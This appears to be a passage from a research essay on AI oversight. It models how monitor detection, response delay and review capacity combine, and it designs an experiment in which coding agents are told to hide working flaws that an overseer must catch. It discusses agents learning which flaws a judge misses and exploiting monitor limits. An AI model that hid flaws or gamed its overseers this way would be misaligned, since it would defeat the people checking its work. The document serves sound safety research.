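Halving detection lowers the result by 36 percentage points when responses are fast and by 18 when they are slow. A test on the percentages would therefore find an interaction, but a test on their logarithms would not, because halving detection halves the result in both cases. A finding of "no interaction" means little unless the researchers say which measure they used, and they should choose it before seeing the data. Harm that gets through is usually the more relevant measure for safety.

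Itkin's effects add because delay and labels act on different parts of the model and show up in different outcomes. A small change to the model would connect them. Suppose the overseer in the enforcement equation estimated rule-breaking by counting flagged agents. If the true share of rule-breakers is x, the share it flags is

F + (D − F)x

Each extra rule-breaker now raises the alarm only D − F times as much as before, where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. This weakens the overseer's reaction to a change in behaviour, so behaviour can stay steady under a longer delay. In the worked case from the preprint, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise the critical delay from 0.47 to about 0.61, and the share of agents breaking the rules at balance from 63% to 66%. This assumes that errors affect only the alarm and that the overseer still punishes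 only rule-breakers.

An AI monitor that raises alarms based on its own verdicts is more like this modified version than Itkin's original. His finding of independence comes from one simulation, so a company would be wrong to assume it can fix slow responses and poor detection as unrelated problems.

### An experiment with language models

The following design would test the limits together on real models. Its numbers are illustrative, and a pilot would have to adjust them.

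In each run, a coding agent makes 60 changes, one after another, to a small software project in an isolated test environment. The researchers instruct it to hide a working flaw in 12 changes of its choice and to do the rest properly. Tests that neither the agent nor the overseer can see establish which changes are flawed. The overseer reads each change it has time for and accepts or rejects it. The agent sees each verdict once it takes effect, so it can learn what gets through.

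Every change goes live after a random number of further changes, ten on average. A rejection that takes effect before then removes the flaw, and a later one fails. The researchers cross four variables:

| Variable | Settings |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | Four overseen models, the weakest about as capable as the overseer, which stays the same throughout |
| Detection | The answer key; a real judge; random errors at the judge's measured rates |
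| Delay | Verdicts take effect after 0, 2 or 5 further changes |
| Review capacity | 60, 45 or 30 of the 60 changes, picked at random |

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, or cells. Targeting stays fixed at random choice, because comparing three targeting rules would triple the number of cells. Targeting would be a good variable for a second experiment, once the first has shown where capacity is the bottleneck.

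The main hypothesis is that oversight by the real judge fails more often as the overseen model becomes more capable, and that failures increase more steeply than they would if the judge's errors occurred at random at the same rates. The researchers measure the error rates for each overseen model before the runs begin. Random errors have no pattern for an agent to discover, but if a capable agent discovers which flaws the real judge can't see, the judge's detection rate will fall during the run.

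With the answer key, detection is perfect, so any rise in failures with capability must have another cause. The most likely cause is that stronger models plant more flaws that work, as happened in Engels and colleagues' code game. The researchers should therefore report how many of the 12 flaws worked and how often a model refused to plant any.

Oversight fails in a run if more than six changes, 10% of the total, go live with a working flaw. The researchers fix this threshold before collecting data because a different threshold could change which limit seems to matter most. About 25% of runs would fail at the middle settings of delay and capacity if all 12 flaws work, the overseer detects 90% of those it reviews, and the limits act separately. Almost none would fail at the easiest settings, and about 92% would fail at the hardest. Failure rates well above these predictions would suggest that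 the agent had found a way to exploit the limits.

Two baselines, each run with all four models, add eight cells. In the first, every change goes live, which shows how much damage the agent does without oversight. In the second, simple deference, the agent labels each change as sound or faulty and the overseer accepts the label. If the agent labels its 12 flawed changes as sound, this overseer is still right about the other 48 of the 60 changes, an accuracy of 80%, but it stops none of the flaws. A judge that stops no more flaws than deference does adds nothing as an overseer.

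The researchers also need to count the valid changes that the judge rejects, because otherwise a judge that rejected everything would look perfect. They should also examine runs that end abnormally. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system had ended when a content filter crashed the agent in charge. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In an oversight experiment, researchers could mistake such a crash for a failure by the agent or a success by the overseer.

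### How many runs it takes

In Itkin's test of a learning regulator, 32% of 50 runs ran away with the ordinary overseer and 20% of 50 with the learning one. Suppose those were the true rates. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each condition, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false positive, is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With p₁ = 0.32 and p₂ = 0.20, the formula gives 206, and a slightly more exact version gives 209, so the comparison needs about 210 runs per condition. With 50 runs per condition, it would detect a real difference of this size only about 28% of the time.

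Running each of the 108 cells 210 times would take 22,680 runs. Estimating the average effect of each limit takes far fewer, because the limits are crossed and runs can be pooled across cells. Each delay covers 36 cells, so six runs per cell give 216 runs for each delay. Each overseen model covers 27 cells, so eight runs per cell give 216 runs for each model. At eight runs per cell, 864 runs plus the baselines could therefore detect average differences of this size.

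Testing for an interaction takes more runs because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. For example, testing whether delay raises failures by 12 percentage points more under the real judge than under random errors takes about 420 runs for every combination of delay and detection. Each combination covers 12 cells, so the design would need 35 runs per cell, or 3,780 in total. Testing whether this interaction also changes with capability would take even more. Researchers should name the few comparisons they care about in advance, because a design with 108 cells offers many chances to find a difference by luck.

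These figures assume that runs are independent. Thirty-five runs on the same project give less information than one run on each of 35 projects, since the flaws in one project may be unusually hard to find. Using the same set of projects in every cell makes the comparisons fairer, provided the set is large. Counting the flaws that get through, rather than recording only whether a run failed, would also give more information per run.

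Rare failures are even harder to measure. If oversight never fails in 210 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

### Reaching beyond the models tested

An experiment on today's models can't directly test oversight of much stronger ones, but some results would make an extrapolation more believable. The researchers could fit a trend to the three weaker overseen models and publish a prediction for the strongest before testing it. A correct prediction would be modest evidence that the trend continues a little further. The evidence would be stronger if the trend also held for a second overseer at the same measured gaps, and if it still held after serious efforts to make the agent better at hiding flaws, such as training it to do so.

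Knowing which step failed would also help, because researchers can't tell from the failure rate alone what to forecast. If failures rise because the judge can't recognise a particular kind of flaw, researchers can ask whether stronger models will produce more flaws of that kind. If failures rise because the agent works faster than verdicts arrive, forecasting speed matters more than forecasting skill.

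More runs with the same four models would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't show what would happen with a fifth. Success with the answer key wouldn't show this either, because the key's detection stays perfect however capable the agent becomes. Random errors can only reproduce rates that the researchers have already measured, so they can't show how well a judge would detect flaws from a stronger agent. A task that the weakest model already does perfectly can't show the effect of extra capability. An agent that plants flaws because it was instructed to may behave differently from one that has its own reasons to hide something. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work: a method might succeed only in subjects where somebody already knows the right answers, which are the ones where people need it least.
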